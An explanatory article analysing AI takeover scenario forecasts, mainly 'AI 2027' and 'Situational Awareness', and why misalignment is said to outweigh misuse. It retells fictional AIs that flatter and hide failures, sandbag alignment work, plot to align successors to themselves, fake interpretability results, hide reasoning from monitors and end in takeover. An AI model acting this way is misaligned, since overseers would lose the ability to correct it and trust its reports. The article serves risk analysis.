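# Scenario forecasts in which AI misalignment becomes the main danger once AI automates AI research

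## What the forecasts claim and how to read them

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one future that its authors consider plausible. Since 2024, several researchers have written such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024), and *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI. Both describe the years in which AI systems take over research at AI companies.

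The two works present dangers in much the same order, with terrorists and spies first and the AI itself later. In *AI 2027*, an early model could help terrorists design a bioweapon, and China later steals a stronger model. Aschenbrenner's chapter on securing the laboratories against Chinese espionage comes directly before his chapter on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, tells a similar story of a system that automates its company's research while hiding aims of its own.

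*AI 2027* dates the change of emphasis to April 2027. The leading company expects to keep its newest model in-house, so its safety team spends less effort on the usual defences against outsiders and more on whether the model has the right goals. The crossover is broader than this change in one team's work. It is the point in a scenario from which misalignment, rather than misuse, determines the outcome.

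### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when people, whether terrorists, criminals, states or company insiders, deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment occurs when an AI system has goals or habits that differ from those its developers intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), distinguishes the two by whether the user or the AI is the adversary. Either can involve the same weapon. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI kills humanity by releasing a bioweapon on its own initiative, which is misalignment. If a terrorist got the design for the same pathogen from a chatbot and released it, that would be misuse.

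The DeepMind definitions differ somewhat in borderline cases. For Shah and colleagues, misuse goes against the developer's intent, which arguably excludes a chief executive who uses the company's own AI to seize power. The wider definition includes that case. Shah and colleagues also require that a misaligned AI cause harm "knowingly", although they read the word broadly enough to cover a bias that training has made instinctive. The scenario writers worry most about a narrower case, adversarial misalignment, in which the AI knows that its aims differ from its developers' and secretly works against them. A chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings is misaligned, but not adversarially.

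Misuse can end in catastrophe only if someone wants to cause harm and has access to a model capable of helping. Developers can do little about what strangers want, so they try to limit access. They train models to refuse, monitor what users ask for, and restrict the most dangerous abilities to vetted customers. They also guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run and alter it. A company can test many of these safeguards by having its own staff attempt the misuse.

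Harm from misalignment requires an AI with aims of its own and enough power to act on them. That power might come from computing resources, people's trust or control over systems that people depend on. Security against outsiders is of limited help because the AI is already inside the company. Shah and colleagues therefore propose that developers first try to train the model well, and then limit and monitor it as they would an employee they do not trust. Misalignment can also combine with other dangers, for example if a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company.

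### Three meanings of "dominates"

The claim that misalignment dominates misuse can mean that misalignment is the more likely catastrophe, that it is the more severe or irreversible one, or that it drives the scenario's plot. Any of these can easily be true without the others. For example, an engineered pandemic could be more likely in the next decade than an AI takeover, but civilisation could rebuild after the pandemic, while the takeover could be permanent.

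*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* states the argument from severity most plainly. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judge that humanity can probably survive large cyberattacks, new biological weapons, wars and extreme concentrations of power. They regard permanent disempowerment by AI systems as the greater and less reversible risk. One can accept this ranking without estimating how likely each outcome is. The ranking is weakest for concentrations of power, because humanity might survive a dictatorship that runs on obedient AI but never overthrow it.

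Most scenarios show only the third meaning. *AI 2027* was meant as somewhat more than a plot. Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, told Daniel Filan (2026), in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, that on the largest points, including misalignment, the team tried to write what it thought most likely. When Filan asked how the team had settled on a misaligned AI, Lifland answered that this was probably just the members' median view going in. They had built numerical models of how fast AI would improve but had nothing comparable for whether alignment would succeed. Their judgment was also about whether the AI would turn out misaligned or aligned, and did not compare the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment with the chance of one from misuse. Lifland himself puts the probability that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 percent.

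The scenario format can also distort a forecast by leaving out shocks that are unlikely in any given month. Lifland gave Filan the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The chance that it happens within two years is about 52 percent, but a writer who picks the most likely outcome for every month will never include it. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* has too few such shocks. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be such a shock, so its absence from a scenario is weak evidence that it is improbable.

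Details deserve even less weight than the outline. The team had to give its AI a specific goal, and Lifland recalled that they thought the one they chose was perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely. The year in the title was the team's single most likely year for the arrival of AI that can do nearly everything, but their median estimates were later. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group specifies that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out any slowdown that governments might impose.

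### The milestones and the research progress multiplier

The scenarios time their turning points by what AI can do inside an AI company. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, lists four milestones and estimates how much each would speed up research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later added two more, the automated coder and the top-expert-dominating AI.

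| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in *AI 2027*, race ending | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | Later addition | None given |
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task of the company's best engineer, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the intellectual work of AI research at or above the level of the best humans, including the choice of what to study | August 2027 | 25 |
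| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all intellectual tasks, at least as well as top human experts | Later addition | None given |
| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

A company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's top coder. An automated coder is an easier milestone because it only has to match the output of the human coding staff working without AI.

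The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher matters most for who is in charge. A superhuman coder can build and run experiments, but the company still needs its best scientists to decide which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. The forecasters call this skill research taste. A superhuman AI researcher has it too, so the company no longer needs those scientists to direct the work.

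The research progress multiplier measures how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it stays low at first. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold, but they estimate a multiplier of only 5 because experiments take as long as before and people must still interpret them. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5 times faster.

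A multiplier measures how fast research moves, not how much progress is possible. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a given ability has halved every year under human research, and automation then brings a multiplier of 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten more years, the automated ones run into them after 18 to 37 days. By then the cost has halved five to ten times, making training between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper, and it levels off.

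The same arithmetic produces the dates in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers working alone, with a fixed stock of computers, would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. A constant multiplier of 25 shortens that to nine months, and a multiplier of 250 to four weeks. Their simulation gradually raises the multiplier between those values and puts the two milestones about four months apart. The inputs are very uncertain. The 80 percent range for the 19-year estimate is 2.3 to 380 years, and they have since added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

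### Why a crossover would happen

The forecasts have different plots but share a four-step argument. Automated research raises capability quickly; humans can no longer check the work; the strongest models stay inside the company, where outsiders cannot misuse them; and the AI gains influence over the design of its successor. Each step is an assumption that could be wrong even if the others are right.

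The forecasts begin with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress feeds itself and becomes very fast. Shah and colleagues also find such a loop plausible and point out that it would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. The loop could fail if experiments remain slow, or if new ideas become harder to find faster than AI systems get better at research. Both developers studying the models and people misusing them would then have years with each generation.

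In these forecasts, people lose the ability to check AI's work partly because it works too fast and partly because it becomes more skilled than they are. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what the first superhuman coder does in one. Aschenbrenner saw an early form of the problem in 2024, when companies were already paying expert programmers to rate code written by chatbots. *Situational Awareness* (chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*) predicts that even the best experts will soon not be good enough. The forecasts have to assume that other AI systems cannot do the checking instead, whereas Shah and colleagues hope to use them for exactly that. Much also depends on whether people can read the AI's reasoning. The AI Futures Project concedes that if the first systems to automate research still reason in English that mostly reflects their actual thinking, misalignment becomes much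 easier to notice and the story more hopeful.

The forecasts treat misuse as a lesser danger mainly because they assume the models stay secret, and this may be their most fragile assumption. A terrorist cannot use a model that only a company's staff can reach. This protection lasts only while nobody steals the weights and open-weight models, which anyone can download, stay well behind. *AI 2027* describes a theft of weights and, later, the public release of a cheaper model that outside testers retrain to give effective guidance on bioweapons. Secrecy also doesn't protect against insiders. The AI Futures Project warns in its summary that a small number of people who aligned a superintelligence to their own goals could take total power.

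The last step explains why an AI with its own aims would stay at the company that built it instead of escaping. Lifland told Filan that an escaped AI would find few chips to run on, because the leading companies control most of them, and would risk turning people against it. An AI that stays can use the company's computers and, as managers come to rely on it, gains control over a growing share of the company's decisions. It can also help build the next model and give that model its own goals. To do so, it must solve an alignment problem that its makers couldn't, without them noticing. Lifland thinks it could, mainly because it would put far more research effort into the problem, perhaps a thousand times as much as humans could. He places the scenario's point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the first deaths.

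None of the four steps shows that the AI would have goals of its own. All four could hold even if the AI's goals matched its developers' exactly, in which case power would pass to whoever directs the company. The AI Futures Project expects the goals to differ because training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where someone can tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. The group says the research literature has no consensus on what goals such training would produce.

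## AI 2027

Five people wrote *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He got many things wrong in that scenario but correctly predicted models that reason in written steps, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises American policymakers, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander, who describes himself in *Introducing AI 2027* as a part-time volunteer, rewrote the group's material as a story.

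The authors started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis move by move, and collected comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and technical AI work. They first wrote the ending in which AI takes over, because it followed from what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the hopeful ending by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point, and they do not present the two endings as equally likely.

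*AI 2027* has firmer support for its account of events through the end of 2026, which extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, than for what follows. In 2027 AI begins to speed up its own development, and the scenario says that year's events could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than described. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began. The group has since revised its dates.

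### From Agent-1 to the theft of Agent-2

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The plot centers on OpenBrain's successive models.

| Model | Arrives | Research progress multiplier | Alignment, in the authors' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
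| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August | Misaligned but not adversarial |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Adversarially misaligned |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | None given | Serves Agent-4 |

OpenBrain builds Agent-1 to help with AI research, but the training that teaches it to code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. With doctoral-level knowledge of every field, it could also substantially help terrorists design a bioweapon. The company assures the government that it has trained the model to refuse such requests. The training uses a model specification, or Spec, a document of goals and rules that the model memorises and learns to reason about.

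The same training therefore has to make Agent-1 both refuse to help terrorists and be honest with its developers. OpenBrain's alignment team cannot tell whether Agent-1 has adopted these rules or follows them only where someone checks. Both kinds of model would pass the same tests, and nobody can yet read a model's internals well enough to distinguish them.

OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public in early 2026 and a version ten times cheaper late that year. Despite the worry about bioweapons, AI 2027 describes no attack at this stage.

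By January 2027, Agent-2 is tripling the speed of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain never really finishes training it and updates its weights every day. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which ones to run. The safety team finds that an escaped copy might be able to hack into servers, install itself there and avoid detection, but the team's test does not show whether Agent-2 would try. OpenBrain says it is withholding the model because of this danger, but it also wants to keep Agent-2 for its own research. About 200 employees, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

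In February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The theft is the most serious hostile act by humans in the story's first two years, but China's DeepCent uses the model to speed up its own research, and China does not attack anyone with it. By August DeepCent has a research multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, and is two months behind.

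Those two months shape the outcome more than anything DeepCent does with the stolen model. Whenever someone at OpenBrain later proposes to stop and check whether an AI is safe, someone else answers that China would take the lead. In the AI Futures Project's account, the theft therefore helps cause the disaster. Misuse and misalignment are connected in this scenario, because a security failure makes an alignment failure much harder to correct.

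### Agent-3 and the change of emphasis

In March 2027 thousands of Agent-2 copies find two improvements that make Agent-3 possible. The first is a training cycle in which OpenBrain gives a model far more computing time than usual to produce better answers, trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and then repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go this way. In the story, models have become good enough at judging open-ended work that the method now improves them at many other tasks.

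The second improvement is what AI 2027 calls neuralese, reasoning that a model never writes down. When a language model of 2025 needs to think at length, it writes words and reads them back, and each word fragment carries only about 17 bits of information. With neuralese, the model instead feeds its internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, back into itself. That could carry over a thousand times as much information, but people cannot read it. Before neuralese, researchers could learn a good deal about what a model was thinking from its written notes.

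Much of the plot depends on this loss of readable reasoning. The AI Futures Project wrote that, to its knowledge, no leading company had put neuralese into its best models, probably because it made training less efficient for a small gain. It guessed that the tradeoff would be more favorable by April 2027. "AI 2027" also describes two other ways companies could lose readable reasoning. Models might learn to think in an efficient artificial language, or companies might reward English reasoning for looking nice, which could teach models to hide messages to each other in harmless prose. These changes may not happen, and "AI 2027" says its story would be more hopeful if models reasoned in readable English.

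Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times normal speed. Because of bottlenecks outside coding, algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI. But automated coding also lets OpenBrain quickly build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks, including choosing experiments, and this helps produce a superhuman AI researcher.

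The company plans to keep Agent-3 in-house, and in April its safety team shifts its focus from defences against outsiders to the model's goals. The team plans to align Agent-3 with existing techniques, verify that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to help align its successor.

The first step partly succeeds. Agent-3 does not scheme against the company, but it aims for results that look good to OpenBrain, which are not always good. It flatters users and hides evidence of failure. Before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training continues, but the team cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

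The second step is inconclusive. The team sets traps, such as telling Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave, or that an activist wants to free it. Agent-3 behaves well, but by now it is clever enough to guess that such traps exist. Its behavior is consistent with a model that has accepted the Spec, one that would act differently in new circumstances, or one that is biding its time. Without specific evidence to the contrary, most people with access to the project assume the best and proceed to the third step.

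In "AI 2027", outsiders are in no position to correct OpenBrain. The company had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the institute learns nothing about models used only internally. New security rules push out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they would talk to the press. Secrecy keeps terrorists from getting Agent-3, but it also prevents independent testing.

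In June the multiplier reaches 10, and OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Most of its human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, but research would run at half the speed if the best researchers all left.

Misuse becomes a concern again in July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. A week earlier, outside evaluators had retrained the model on public data about biological weapons that OpenBrain had left out of its original training data. The retrained model looked alarmingly good at guiding amateurs through designing a bioweapon. The government believes that if terrorists got the weights, there would be a significant chance the model would destroy civilisation. But on OpenBrain's own servers, Agent-3-mini is extremely resistant to attempts to talk it out of its rules, so terrorists get little from it.

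AI 2027 places the most dangerous moment for misuse three months after the safety team has moved on to other work. The scenario gets past this moment by assuming that the model keeps refusing and that nobody steals it. The second assumption is open to doubt, since Agent-2's weights were stolen from OpenBrain in February. OpenBrain has since closed many of the fast connections out of its data centres, and AI 2027 estimates that a similar theft of Agent-3 would now take over three months. But this estimate relies on the size of Agent-3's file, about ten terabytes. A model that costs a tenth as much to run would presumably be a smaller file and quicker to steal.

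By August the multiplier is 25, and the White House has begun to plan for the intelligence explosion. Most of the planning concerns China. A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, which they think is unlikely. They agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

### How training produces an adversary

In AI 2027, Agent-4 becomes hostile through ordinary training, without any accident or sabotage. The AI Futures Project calls this part speculation but describes the steps in detail.

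Training begins with text prediction. To predict text by many different people, the model must be able to imitate any author, and it has no fixed character of its own. AI 2027 treats the model as harmless at this stage. OpenBrain then rewards it for acting as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this assistant character becomes a stable part of the model. The model also learns what it is and who is training it.

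The problem starts when OpenBrain trains the model to complete long, difficult tasks by itself. Training now rewards success, and the assistant's character makes success harder. "AI 2027" describes several ways that character could erode. The model might loosen its idea of honesty until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase, or a claim that might be true, as a lie. It might also come to rank honesty below helpfulness and accept lying when a task requires it.

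A third kind of erosion turns means into ends. A model might learn to gather information and resources and to impress people because these help with many tasks. At first it does so in order to be a better assistant. But working out that connection every time takes computation and sometimes slows the model down, so training gradually removes this step, and the model ends up gathering resources for their own sake.

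Agent-3 is somewhat misaligned but doesn't understand how much. It mostly does what people tell it, lies when that makes it look better, and gives little thought to its long-term goals. AI 2027 compares correcting it further to lecturing a teenager who has learned to nod. The model has learned what its trainers want to see, so more training may change what it shows them without changing its goals.

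Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and is trained much further in the same way. Simulated companies of Agent-4 copies work on long research projects, while other copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade their results and behaviour. Agent-3 cannot follow Agent-4's neuralese any better than people can follow Agent-3's, and Agent-4 can predict exactly what Agent-3 will rate highly. The grading therefore rewards Agent-4 for appearing well-behaved. Its strongest drives become writing working code, solving problems quickly and using computing resources well. It also acquires a general drive to gain knowledge and power, though at first power means little more than getting extra chips for an experiment.

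Individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being switched off, because this happens routinely in research. But the collective tries to preserve itself and expand, much as a company does even though its employees come and go. It is willing to deceive OpenBrain, and it knows that OpenBrain wants something different. This knowledge makes Agent-4 adversarial, unlike Agent-3.

The account is weakest in the step from Agent-3 to Agent-4. It is easy to see how rewarding results would produce a model that cuts corners. A collective with a shared long-term plan needs more explanation, and AI 2027 mostly explains it by assuming more training and greater self-knowledge. It cites early findings from real systems, such as OpenAI models that cheated a grading program during training while writing that they were about to hack it, but that behaviour resembles Agent-3's more than Agent-4's. In the story Agent-4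 has almost no concern for human preferences, though AI 2027 treats it as quite plausible that a real counterpart would care to some extent. Even a little concern might change the race ending, because there the AI kills people for being in its way, not out of hatred.

### Agent-4 and the crossover

In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times the speed of human thought. Each is better at AI research than any human, and the multiplier reaches 50, so the company makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. (The project's own table of milestones puts the superhuman AI researcher in August, but Agent-4 enters the narrative a month later.)

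Agent-4 does most of its assigned work, because people would retrain it if it did less. It deliberately underperforms on the small part of alignment research that might fix or reveal its misalignment. It plans to stay at OpenBrain, earn trust and design Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of following the Spec. It also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, a job it was given because it is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese spies.

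The crossover comes in September rather than April. Agent-3 was flawed, but it had no plan of its own. Its copies even tried, to some extent, to align Agent-4 to the Spec. They failed for much the same reasons as the human staff, because they could not tell whether they had succeeded and the people in charge would not give up performance for safety. The company still needed its best scientists then, and it could have gone back to an older model without a struggle. In July, a leak of Agent-3-mini could still have been catastrophic. From September, anyone who wants to correct the AI must first outwit it at AI research, its strongest field, on computers that it guards.

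In "AI 2027", OpenBrain's safety team turns to the right problem in April, but by September the problem is more than the team can handle. April to August contain a little over five years of algorithmic progress at the human pace, if one estimates the multiplier for the months in which the scenario gives none. The people who have to judge the results work no faster than before. OpenBrain has about ten experienced alignment researchers with access to the project, and although Agent-3 can write code for their experiments, they cannot trust it to distinguish a good solution from one that merely looks good.

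Even so, Agent-4 comes under suspicion. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. Software that monitors Agent-4's internal activity also detects thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The evidence is inconclusive because the monitoring software is prone to false alarms. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. The leadership hesitates because DeepCent is two months behind.

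In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to run the project. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that everything now depends on an AI that may be working against them. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give away America's lead. The chief executive proposes to carry on at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 for this proposal in one ending and 6–4 against it in the other.

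The humans in the scenario are somewhat lucky to get this far. The AI Futures Project considers it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, in which case there would be no memo and no vote. It is also unsure how much effort a real company would put into trying to catch one.

### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain amends the Spec and retrains the model a little. The warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains, and Agent-4 becomes more careful.

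Agent-4 now has to build a successor, Agent-5, that shares its aims. It can do most of this work openly, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks much like aligning Agent-5 to the Spec. Agent-4's own drives are too muddled to write down, so it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Older models still monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far too weak to do this well, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 builds a tool for reading AI minds that passes every test but falsely reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. The committee, delighted with Agent-5's advice, gives it more freedom. China offers large concessions in return for a joint pause, partly because its leader is frightened by evidence of misalignment. The President rejects the offer because America is winning.

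By December, senior politicians and generals with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours every day. Some people warn that it is gathering power, but the public remembers that earlier fears of AI-made bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes "never materialized", and dismisses the new warnings too. According to the AI Futures Project, this is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

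AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 tells officials what many already believe, that the AI is safe and that China is the threat, and its advice is better than anyone else's. This makes the story's politics easier to believe, but it also means that the outcome depends on people making poor choices. A more suspicious committee, or a President who accepted the Chinese offer, could have changed it.

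OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. AI 2027 adds in a note that this safety case is true. The company has therefore solved the problem of misuse by outsiders, but the same AI will later kill nearly everyone. This event separates misuse from misalignment more sharply than any other in the story. Agent-5 loses nothing by refusing to help a terrorist, because a terrorist's plans would only interfere with its own.

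Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both countries set up special zones where AIs direct the construction of factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The two governments believe that Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it actually serves the two AIs, which prefer a bargain to a war.

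Consensus-1 then waits. Diseases and poverty disappear, and most people conclude that alignment has succeeded. By early 2030 the robot economy needs the land that people occupy. In the middle of the year Consensus-1 itself uses biological weapons, which people in 2025 had feared terrorists might make with Agent-1's help. It releases a dozen quietly spreading ones in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

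### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks its copies' shared memory, so they have to send each other messages in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times as much alignment expertise.

The enlarged team takes saved versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolates them and asks each the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another under detailed questioning. The team discovers that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this so it could use the knowledge on Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

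The replacement, Safer-1, must reason in English instead of neuralese. Other software rewords its thoughts so that it cannot easily hide codes in its phrasing. These restrictions slow AI research, lowering the multiplier from Agent-4's 70 to 20. Safer-1 is not aligned either, because its training was much the same as Agent-4's. But people can read its plans, so it cannot carry out a serious plot unnoticed.

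Because the models' reasoning is readable, the researchers can also see whether a change in training has worked, which they could never do with Agent-4. They try many training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts and compare them with the Spec. By January 2028 they have produced Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned. The AI Futures Project suggests that the better method might spend 40 percent of the training budget on alignment instead of 1 percent. Safer-2 can read the thoughts of its more advanced successor, Safer-3, even though people cannot. In April 2028, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence.

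The safety of each later model depends on the earlier ones. By the time of Safer-4, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the safety case. Some of the researchers beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent has caught up during the slowdown. America regains its lead only because the President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The good outcome therefore requires a different vote, a quick technical success, and a lead large enough to allow time for that success.

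Misalignment still determines the outcome in China. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same problem as Agent-4, but it picks an alignment method that it expects not to slow its progress, and the method fails. In July 2028 the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government in return for resources in space, and Safer-4 accepts on America's behalf. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China, the country's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress them, and a bloodless coup follows. Humanity survives in this ending partly because the misaligned superintelligence is weaker than Safer-4 and has something to gain from a deal.

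The authors prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not recommend this path. They reject many of the decisions in both branches and think the slowdown branch makes optimistic assumptions about how easy alignment will be. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group had since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

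The last of those aims addresses a problem the slowdown branch leaves unsolved, which is who should give orders to an obedient AI. The enlarged Oversight Committee has between ten and twenty members, half of them technology executives and half officials, including the President. When asked for the most dangerous thing it could do, Safer-3 has already given them a plan for an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. A few members fantasise about taking over the world. They could try to make the AIs secretly loyal to themselves, but the AIs' readable reasoning would reveal this, just as it reveals a disloyal AI. The committee also lets all its members see one another's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest.

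These checks hold long enough for a fair presidential election in 2028, and most people end up prosperous. The authors do not think the arrangement can last, because the public would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The members would then have to surrender control or use the AI to end democracy. The authors find both outcomes plausible, and suspect the members would have decided between them by 2028, before anyone outside the committee knew there was a choice.

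## Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) extends trends and argues from them. It has no characters or ending, unlike *AI 2027*, which follows one invented company month by month. Aschenbrenner published the essay in June 2024, after a year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He calls the scenario it describes the single most likely one for the rest of the decade. The title refers to an understanding of what is coming, which he believes only a few hundred people have, most of them in San Francisco.

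Automated AI research is the turning point here too. But Aschenbrenner does not think misalignment is the biggest danger that follows from it.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures AI progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, he counts it the same as a tenfold larger cluster of chips.

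Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Aschenbrenner estimates that computing power and algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute. Effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he compares the change in the models' ability to that from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, or a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company could then train an equally good model in about a minute.

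"Situational Awareness" calls a third source of progress "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that keep a model from using what it has already learned. For example, letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem can help more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. The biggest remaining handicap in 2024 was that models could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens (the word fragments they read and write), which corresponds to a few minutes of human thought. A few million tokens would correspond to months of work on one project.

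Together these gains lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Aschenbrenner defines as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He finds AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. His AGI is close to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher, since he imagines millions of copies as good as Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most gifted scientists.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that the case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The weakest is probably the step from effective compute to ability, because the trend lines measure only computing power and efficiency, and the comparison with schoolchildren is only an analogy. Aschenbrenner worries more about running out of training data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, while a cleaned-up copy of much of the public web held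 about 30 trillion. He guesses that companies will get around the shortage by having models practise on problems, as AlphaGo practised Go against itself, but he sees a real chance that progress stalls. He also thinks that AGI could be a long way off if it has not arrived by the early 2030s, because spending cannot keep growing this fast after that.

Well-informed people still disagreed about the timing in late 2026. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent.

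### A decade of research in a year

Aschenbrenner expects companies to be able to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers soon after AI can do the job. By 2027, he expects computing power equal to tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, at about $1 per chip per hour. At OpenAI's 2024 price for GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is the output of about 200 million people working day and night. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of about 100 million people.

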